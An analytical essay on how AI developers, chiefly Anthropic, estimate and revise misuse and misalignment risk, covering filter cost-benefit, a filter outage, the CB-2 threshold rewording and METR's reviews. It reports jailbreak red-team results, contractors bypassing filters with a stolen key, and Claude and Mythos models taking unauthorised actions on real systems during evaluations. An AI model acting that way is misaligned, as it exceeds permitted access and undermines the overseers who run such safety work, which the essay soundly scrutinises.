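Suppose the developer now thinks there is a 50% chance that the first estimate was right, a 40% chance that it was ten times too high, and a 10% chance that it was a hundred times too high. A study could reveal which is true, and its value depends on the decision it would inform.

- **The basic filter.** It prevents $3.2 billion a year on average, so the developer will keep it unless the study shows that the estimate was a hundred times too high. Dropping it would then save $40 million ($100 million minus $60 million). With a 10% chance of that result, the study is worth $4 million a year.
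- **The stricter setting.** It prevents $325 million on average, slightly more than its cost of $300 million, so the developer will keep it for now. The study would justify dropping it in both of the other cases, saving $240 million or $294 million. That makes the study worth about $125 million a year.

The same study is worth about thirty times as much for the second decision. Better evidence is worth paying for when the estimate is near the point where a costly decision would change. It has little value if the same option is best across the whole plausible range, so Anthropic could reasonably skip trials for models that were going to get the stronger safeguards anyway.

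These values are upper limits, because no real study would remove all the uncertainty. A laboratory trial can narrow the range for novices' success rates, but it doesn't measure how many people want to attack, and in GovAI's model that unknown leaves the added risk uncertain by a factor of 100. Results also go out of date, so if a new model makes the study irrelevant after six months, the developer gets only half a year's value from it.

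On the other hand, a published result helps every developer and government that faces a similar choice. If a trial's result were worth $20 million to each of five developers, none would pay $50 million for the trial alone, but together they would gain twice its cost. This is a good reason to fund trials jointly. For example, the Frontier Model Forum partly funded the trial with 153 novices.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the filters if later evidence raises the estimate. But it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so evidence is far more useful before such a release than after it.

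### Keeping the safety margin out of the estimate

A decision-maker needs to know the best estimate, its range, and how much caution someone has added. If a report combines these into one number or label, nobody can tell which part to change when new evidence arrives.

Anthropic's rating for misalignment risk is a recent example. In February, the company rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". In a later risk report, it put the risk higher but kept the rating at very low. On 24 July 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic still described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. Three weeks later, it raised its rating to low in the August risk report.

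Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two disclosures that came in between. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations because of a misconfigured test environment. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the risk report on the security blog ai.rud.is, ten of AISI's 122 runs involved such actions against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the new rating.

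The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but raised the rating to low to reflect uncertainty. ai.rud.is calls the increase "a precautionary bump". Because Anthropic disclosed this, readers can tell which rating the arguments support and how much was added for caution. Once Anthropic has read AISI's transcripts, it can reverse the increase or show that the evidence now supports it. Neither would be possible if it had rewritten the arguments to produce a rating of low.

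Some uncertainty belongs in the estimate itself, though. Suppose the arguments imply a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and have a 95% chance of being sound. If they are unsound, the chance is 1 in 100. The expected chance is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0006

or 6 in 10,000, which is six times what the arguments imply. Most of the risk comes from the possibility that they are wrong. An analyst who reports 6 in 10,000 has added no safety margin. A margin would come on top, for instance by choosing safeguards suited to a risk of 1 in 1,000.

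thezvi takes roughly this view of the August rating. He would call the risk low even if he accepted all of Anthropic's central claims, because the whole analysis could be mistaken. He adds that one of those claims puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at low, so the total can't be very low. If he is right, Anthropic corrected its estimate and mistook the correction for extra caution.

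This is hard to settle with words alone because, as thezvi points out, "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions. The rating was also disputed inside Anthropic. The company had Mythos 5 review a draft of the report and published the review, which described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested", with senior staff on both sides. If the staff had attached probabilities to the labels, it would be clearer whether they disagreed about the risk or only about what to call it.

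### How much protection do the filters give?

An estimate of residual risk depends on how well the safeguards are assumed to work. Assuming that they fail is conservative, and it shows how much the safety of the deployment depends on them. A realistic estimate assumes that they work as well as they did in testing.

The most detailed public measurements come from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which the company published when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Its main concern is therefore a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field, not just one. The report gives these results:

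| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Public challenge against an earlier set of filters | Of 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, 4 got answers to all eight |
| Known jailbreak techniques applied to 25 harmful biology questions | The filters blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts |
| Attacks that had extracted substantial detail from an earlier system | The new filters blocked 98.3%, and an older version 93.1% |

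The four people who succeeded in the public challenge needed about 50 hours on average, and none needed less than 33. The answers they got tended to contain less detail than those of a model without safeguards, although this may be partly because they moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

Anthropic also ran a trial to see whether a jailbreak would help an attacker. It asked 24 people without biology experience to plan how to obtain a virus, and split them into three groups of eight. The first had only the internet, the second had a model without safeguards, and the third had a protected model with a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two, which did about equally well. The jailbreak got the protected model to answer, but the answers didn't help much.

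The third group had an extra day because of technical problems, which makes its poor result more convincing. But with eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic also warns that other jailbreaks may do less damage to the answers. The filters Anthropic deployed were smaller than those in the public challenge and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat.

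From this evidence, Anthropic expected effective public jailbreaks to be available on 10% to 20% of days, or fewer. Entering this in a risk model as a reduction of 80% to 90% is correct for an attacker who tries on a random day and then gives up, but a patient attacker who needs help on 30 separate days could wait and get it within 150 to 300 days.

Waiting might deter many attackers. Righetti assumes that half of attackers drop out each time the working time doubles. If waiting has the same effect, a delay that multiplies the time by five to ten would deter 80% to 90% of them. But an attacker who could ask everything on one good day and save the answers would hardly be delayed. Anthropic says it is less sure of its protection against people who need only brief help, and thezvi thinks a single conversation could matter a great deal to someone stuck on one step.

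thezvi also notes that AISI seems to find new jailbreaks much better than Anthropic's other methods do. An estimate of how often jailbreaks are available depends on someone noticing them, so the developer's own search is likely to give too low a figure.

### Eleven months without the filters

In a footnote to the May 2025 report, Anthropic said that a filter outage would be worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such outages to be rare, but one began that same month.

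The Next Web reports that until April 2026, the biological filters did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many of those companies could not have screened out even the kind of attacker that CB-1 describes.

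After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from contractors whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the safeguard tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The safeguard tests deserve more attention than the others because Anthropic says that an attacker could probably have got hired for that work. If staff drew the 30 transcripts from the 378 flagged ones, they had only an 8% chance of reading any particular one. But they would probably have caught an attacker who needed prolonged help. If 40 of the 378 had come from an attacker, the chance of missing all 40 would be about 3%. The search also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts.

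The gap probably did little harm. The chance that 50,000 contractors would include even one would-be attacker in eleven months is between about 1 in 700 and 1 in 70, based on the rates of attempts that GovAI's model uses for science graduates and for biologists with PhDs. The chance would be higher if attackers had known about the gap and applied for the jobs. Anthropic also thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

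Even so, Anthropic now rates the risk from its models in February as low instead of very low. It wrote that its first report had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic also confirmed a second failure on the same platforms. In April, a few contractors used a stolen access key to reach Mythos Preview, which was available to them without the biological filters for about two weeks.

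These are the ratings in the two reports:

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible, later corrected to low | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

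ai.rud.is counts only two changes and says that automated research stayed at low, but Anthropic's February summary rated it very low. The company may have raised that rating between the two reports.

The change for known weapons came from the safeguards, not from new evidence about uplift. If s is the share of attackers whom the filters stop when they are running, and q is the share who can reach the model without filters, then the share of the original risk that remains is

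q + (1 − q) × (1 − s)

| Filters stop | Remaining risk with no gap | Remaining risk if 5% of attackers can avoid the filters |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% |

The same small gap raises the remaining risk by about half when the filters stop 90% of attackers, and multiplies it by six when they stop 99%. The stronger the filters, the more a developer gains from checking that they are on everywhere, compared with making them stricter. An analyst who applied the measured block rate of 99.7% to the whole service would have assumed that q was zero, which nobody had checked.

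### What strict filters cost biologists

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions. In August 2026, Anthropic explained that it had expected this to frustrate legitimate users, who would be switched to a less capable model whenever they asked about biology. Questions about symptoms or lab results could trigger the switch. Anthropic accepted this frustration because it thought misuse could be catastrophic, and because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

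The broad filter was a big change from May 2025, when Anthropic said its policy did not require "extraordinarily restrictive measures" whose drawbacks were out of proportion to their benefits. The company had since concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, so the expected harm had gone up. The filter was also meant to be temporary.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the filter should block, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad purposes), but it gives no figures for how many harmful requests each version misses.

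If the new version catches as much as the old one, Anthropic lowered the cost of the safeguard without reducing its benefit. In the earlier example, the stricter setting cost $300 million a year but prevented only $60 million of harm once the risk estimate was cut tenfold, so it was no longer worth having. If its cost also fell by 85%, to $45 million, it would be worth having again. A developer that finds its filters too expensive can therefore improve them instead of removing them.

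Anthropic's diagram of the filter shows the safety margin separately from the two zones that the filter always aims to block, which are harmful requests and dual-use requests. The margin is an adjacent band of requests that are very likely harmless but that the filter blocks as a precaution. The August update narrowed this band and left the other two zones unchanged.

As a result, most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A more precise filter won't help researchers in these fields much, because their requests can look exactly like an attacker's, so the developer has to check who is asking. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists access to several Claude models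 with looser biology safeguards, and it has promised similar access to its most capable models. Vetting also costs money, and it creates a new way for attackers to get access, by posing as researchers or stealing their accounts.

### Thresholds, overall judgements and warning levels

A developer also has to decide how an estimate will trigger action. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required a particular set of safeguards for any model that reached a capability threshold. thezvi argues for keeping to such rules even when a case seems like it shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception, which a commitment made in advance is supposed to prevent. He accepts that a company should be able to relax a rule on good evidence, but thinks the evidence should be much better than what companies now require, particularly when a release is pending.

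A fixed threshold is flawed because it depends only on the model's abilities. It requires the same safeguards whether they cost $1 million or $1 billion, however many attackers there are, and even if those attackers could use a free model instead.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, keeps a list of thresholds but relies more on overall judgement. For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is under control, instead of prescribing a fixed safety level. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report that considers abilities, threats and safeguards together and weighs the risks against the benefits. The policy acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

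Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI considers it better for a company to be honest about such limits than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the risk reports still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself.

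Outside reviewers can examine a published judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been right, but a reader who saw only the conclusion would not have known how weak the support was.

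An overall label can also cover a very wide range of probabilities. For novel weapons, thezvi reports that Anthropic gave each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per attacker. The overall range he quotes is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which fits if there are ten such attackers.

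Anthropic expects such an attack to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. If that means $160 trillion, ten times the estimated American loss from the pandemic, the range corresponds to a yearly loss of between $0.8 billion and $320 billion. Anthropic rates this whole range "low, with substantial uncertainty", but a developer can't decide from that rating whether to use the stricter filter setting from the earlier example. The setting costs $300 million and prevents 0.5% of the yearly loss, which is $4 million at the bottom of the range and $1.6 billion at the top.

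Even the top of the range may be too low. thezvi considers a 1% to 10% chance of an attempt low for large states, given the historical record. A week before the risk report, Anthropic cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. This makes a 1% chance hard to defend for those states, although having a programme doesn't mean trying to build something far worse than COVID-19.

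As a possible compromise, developers could keep CB-1 and CB-2 as upper limits and add earlier warning levels tied to measurable results, such as how much time a model saves people in a trial or how often experts have to correct it. They would announce in advance what they would do at each level. A model that removed one important obstacle would then trigger some action, even if nobody could show that it helped with the whole process.

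A developer could use the cost comparison to choose these warning levels. In the example, the basic filter is worth having once the yearly loss from misuse exceeds $2 billion, and the stricter setting once it exceeds $60 billion. The developer could set one level at the trial result it thinks corresponds to a $2 billion loss and another at the result for $60 billion. The conversion from trial results to dollars would be very uncertain, but the developer would have to publish it before seeing a new model's results. If the model then reached a level and the developer took no action, the developer would have to explain why.

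Warning levels work only if developers keep running the tests behind them. According to MCNAIR, Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 depended on evaluations that take a lot of human work, and the newest automated test for that threshold dated from May. If a developer doesn't have the resources to repeat a trial for every model, it could run an automated test between trials and schedule a new trial whenever the score rises by a preset amount.

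## How to tell a correction from a lowered standard

A developer that wants to release a model benefits when an old assumption turns out to be too cautious, partly because it pays for the safeguards and loses customers when filters are strict. The lower risk estimate may well be correct, since cautious assumptions do overstate risk. But outsiders need a way to check that the developer has learned something about the danger and hasn't just relaxed a rule.

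Suppose a policy calls for stricter safeguards if more than 20% of novices succeed at some test with the model's help, and the developer has so far assumed 30%. The model could end up below the threshold because of:

- new evidence, if the developer runs a trial and only 12% succeed
- a new method, if the developer regrades an old trial, no longer counts people who needed a hint, and gets 15% instead of 30%
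- a new definition, if the developer raises the threshold to 40%

A developer could announce that its model is below the threshold after running a new trial, regrading earlier results, or raising the threshold. Only the new trial provides information about what novices can do. Regrading might be an improvement or an excuse, depending on whether real attackers would get hints. Raising the threshold changes how much danger the developer accepts, and a measurement alone can't justify that.

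In 1988, American regulators revised a reactor rule to correct the calculations without lowering the standard. They had new evidence about cooling, so they allowed a new method of calculation, but they kept the temperature limit at 2,200°F. Anyone who distrusted the new method could still compare its results with the same limit.

### When the test changes

A change of method can make a model look weaker when its abilities haven't changed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, mentions a set of questions about laboratory protocols that OpenAI converted from multiple choice to open-ended answers. OpenAI wanted a harder and more realistic test, which is a good reason for the change. But a reader who compared the new scores with older multiple-choice scores could mistake the effect of the harder format for a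 loss of ability.

Anthropic handled a similar change well in its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In one test, models study measurements of some RNA sequences, predict how well other sequences will work, and design new ones. Anthropic had found that two additional measures separated recent models better, so it reported them next to the old ones:

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
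| Prediction, all sequences (old) | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Prediction, top 5% of sequences (new) | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Best design (old) | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Median design (new) | 6.8 | 9.0 |

Opus 4.8 is slightly ahead of Mythos Preview, the stronger model overall, on the old prediction measure, but far behind it on the new one. Anthropic concluded that the lead didn't indicate a material increase in uplift. It had a reason to favor that conclusion, because its case for testing Opus 4.8 lightly depended on the model being no more dangerous than Mythos Preview. The old result is still in the table, so readers can disagree. Anthropic also kept using the old measures to decide whether a score was notable, so the new ones couldn't lower that standard.

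### The rewording of CB-2

Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, on 26 May 2026, in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Two days later, it printed the old and new wording side by side in the Opus 4.8 system card. It kept the new wording in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

| | Old wording | New wording | Effect on the threshold |
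|---|---|---|---|
| Help from the model | Significantly helps attackers | Replaces the scarce expertise that is the main barrier | Harder to reach |
| Result | Attackers get help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | The team can do everything from design to deployment | Harder to reach |
| Example of a team | Moderately resourced, with expert backing | Millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | Probably easier, since the team needs less help |
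| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to reach |
| Comparison | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Unclear |

The new threshold requires more help from a model but less severe harm, so thezvi's claim in *Claude Opus 4.8* that it is strictly harder to cross is only partly right. A model that could replace a leading specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would count now, but wouldn't have under a literal reading of the old text. The more likely case is a model that saves an expert team a year of work without replacing any specialist, which could have counted before but no longer does.

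Anthropic calls the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It argues that its past reasons for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. But this would also be true if Anthropic had raised the threshold, because any model below the old threshold would be below a higher one. To show that the change was only a clarification, Anthropic would need to argue the reverse, that a model below the new threshold is also below the old one.

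In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) instead says that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". thezvi considers "revises" the accurate word.

There is a reasonable case for the revision itself, because "significantly help" is so vague that two careful experts could test the same model and disagree about whether it qualifies. The new wording sets a more specific test, which is whether a team could do without a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world. thezvi objects that a lack of world-class specialists is only one of many obstacles that together protect against such weapons. He thinks a well-funded state might manage with second-tier virologists, and he doubts that the team must be able to do the whole job with the model. In August, he called replacing scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario but worried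 about looking only at that.

The change in wording probably did not decide the result for Opus 4.8. In April, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below CB-2 under the old wording, citing weaknesses in strategic judgement and open-ended scientific reasoning. If that was correct, the weaker Opus 4.8 would also fall below the old threshold, and thezvi understands that it does.

However, Anthropic also wrote that it was uncertain how much Opus 4.8 might speed up weapons work by people who already have expertise. Expert-backed teams were the example in the old wording, so this uncertainty would have made it unclear whether a model had crossed the threshold. Under the new wording, speeding up such a team isn't enough to cross it, however large the effect.

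That gap matters more for stronger models. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 by the new wording in September. It could publish a verdict under each wording for every new model. thezvi hoped Anthropic would say so if Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold but not the new one. So far the wording may have affected the label more than the safeguards, since Anthropic deployed protections for both thresholds with Mythos 5.

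### Clarifications that matter

An earlier change looks more like a clarification. Anthropic's threshold for AI research referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant the pace of progress. This fits the original wording, which referred to progress.

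Even so, the choice of reading may have decided whether Mythos Preview crossed the threshold. If the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported for the model the same month was real, it would have crossed the threshold under the productivity reading. Even a genuine clarification can therefore change a result as much as a revision can, so the developer should report the result under each reading.

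A developer can also lower a standard by redefining the safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The change may have been sensible, since insiders are very hard to stop, but it reduced what the standard required.

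thezvi's demand for much better evidence before a company relaxes a rule applies to definitions too. The if-then commitments on which Anthropic originally built its policy lose much of their force if the company can redefine the ability when a model comes close. One remedy would be to judge any model already awaiting release by the old definition and apply the new one only to later models. This would cost little if the change really were a clarification.

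### What outside reviewers found

In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report gave too little support for its rating of automated research, but still agreed that the risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR based that agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and on the fact that in months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field of research.

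METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's main evidence, a survey of 16 staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

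Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to Anthropic, the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR called this summary inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question.

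Checking only the worrying answers creates a bias even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose that four of 16 people really think a model meets the threshold, and that a fifth of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. On average, 5.6 people will say yes. If the company follows up only with them, it will find the 2.4 who meant no but miss the 0.8 who meant yes and ticked no, so it will end up with 3.2 instead of four. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, although it received only summaries of them.

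METR also noticed that the survey's heading and introduction showed staff that their answers would help determine whether the threshold had been met, and that one table covered abilities "we don't expect to see". It recommended neutral wording, more participants, and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. Its larger objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could also become dangerously fast under partial automation, with AI doing all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction.

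Anthropic responded before publication. METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the missing answer, so it dropped that complaint from a second version of its review. The other main criticisms remained. Anthropic did disclose the answers that pointed towards higher risk when it reported its later survey on Mythos Preview.

METR's independence was limited because Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use that power or remove anything, but METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive material. The review took two months, and by the time it appeared, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review didn't cover.

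A separate outside group reviewed Anthropic's public evidence that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, and again agreed with the conclusion but criticised how it was supported. The decision depended heavily on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. If 30% of all qualified experts would have found the model's help alarming, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that none of the three experts would. With ten experts, the chance falls to 3%.

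The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model could use about $50 worth of tokens (units of text). The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the resources. The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had not reported any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities before release, though it had given outsiders a near-final version to test for other risks.

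### How to revise an estimate

Both reviews found a plausible conclusion with weak support, which is difficult to detect from the conclusion alone. A developer can make its revisions easier to check by following these steps:

1. Record every assumption and the direction in which it probably errs. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the estimate leans high overall, and two analysts may each correct for the same caution.
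2. Say beforehand what evidence would change each assumption. This prevents a developer from repeating a test until it likes the result. Suppose a model's true score is 62, the threshold is 60, and each test has a standard error of 5 points. One test has a 34% chance of putting the model below the threshold, but with three tests there is a 72% chance that at least one does.
3. Look for values that are too low as well as too high. Correcting only the errors that overstate risk can make a balanced estimate worse.
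4. Publish the old and new results side by side. If a change of method or definition affects the decision, readers can see it and judge whether the reason is good enough.
5. Change one assumption at a time, then report the combined effect. This shows which change did the work.
6. Let outsiders check the evidence, including the parts that are too sensitive to publish. They have less to gain from a low estimate, and they may notice a leading question that its author missed.
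7. Name what would reopen the question, such as a stronger model, a failed safeguard or a fixed date. Without this, an estimate based on a 2025 model can go on justifying decisions about its successors.

Anthropic's record on the third step is mixed. In August it raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding the gap in its filters. In 2024 it admitted that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, which would make a model look weaker, and began tracking such gaps. But in the Opus 4.8 system card it left one understated result in place. Mythos Preview had failed a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, and Anthropic thinks this was mainly because its grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach. Anthropic doesn't use this test to decide on thresholds and already applied CB-1 protections, so it prioritised better tests for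 CB-2. That is a fair use of limited time, as long as nobody cites the low score as reassurance.

The fifth step is harder than it looks because the effect of changing one assumption can depend on the others. In GovAI's model of bioterrorism, doubling the number of people without PhDs who attempt an attack adds 0.04 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic if AI changes nothing else. If AI has already raised attackers' abilities as Righetti assumes, the same doubling adds 0.45 points. An analyst could therefore make the assumption look trivial or decisive by choosing the order in which to change the assumptions. Analysts can avoid this by reporting what happens when they change each assumption alone and when they change all the others but leave that one as it was.

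The procedure can stop a developer from presenting a new definition as a finding about the model, but it can't show whether the definition is a good one. For example, whether CB-2 should cover a model that merely speeds up experts depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

Anthropic's policy on outside checks has become somewhat stronger. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has had the authority to request an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. According to thezvi, the Trust did not request a review of the August report, but should request one next time. Anthropic (2026) now also requires public risk reports to show where it removed material.

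### What the STREAM standard covers

STREAM already includes some of these steps. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, and a developer's report on a model can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each.

For full marks, a developer must say which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. It must also say what would prove its conclusions wrong and whether it registered this in advance, and it must describe any notable disagreement over the results. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body.

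McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a threshold that provides strong evidence in only one direction. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting ability, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% is only minor evidence that the ability is present, so more testing is needed. Registering this in advance prevents the developer from later claiming that a score of 65% is reassuring, and critics from claiming that it proves the danger.

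But STREAM applies to one document at a time. A developer could change a threshold between two reports, explain the new one fully in the second, and score full marks on both without mentioning the change. The first version also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, so it isn't sufficient for trials with people and doesn't apply to staff surveys like the one METR criticised. It grades how well a developer reports its tests, not whether the tests are good, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe.

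One more criterion would cover much of the gap by requiring a developer to list every threshold, scoring rule and baseline it had changed since its previous report, with the reason for each change and the result under both versions. Anthropic did part of this for Opus 4.8 by printing both wordings of CB-2 and both sets of RNA scores, but it did not give a separate verdict on the model under the old wording.
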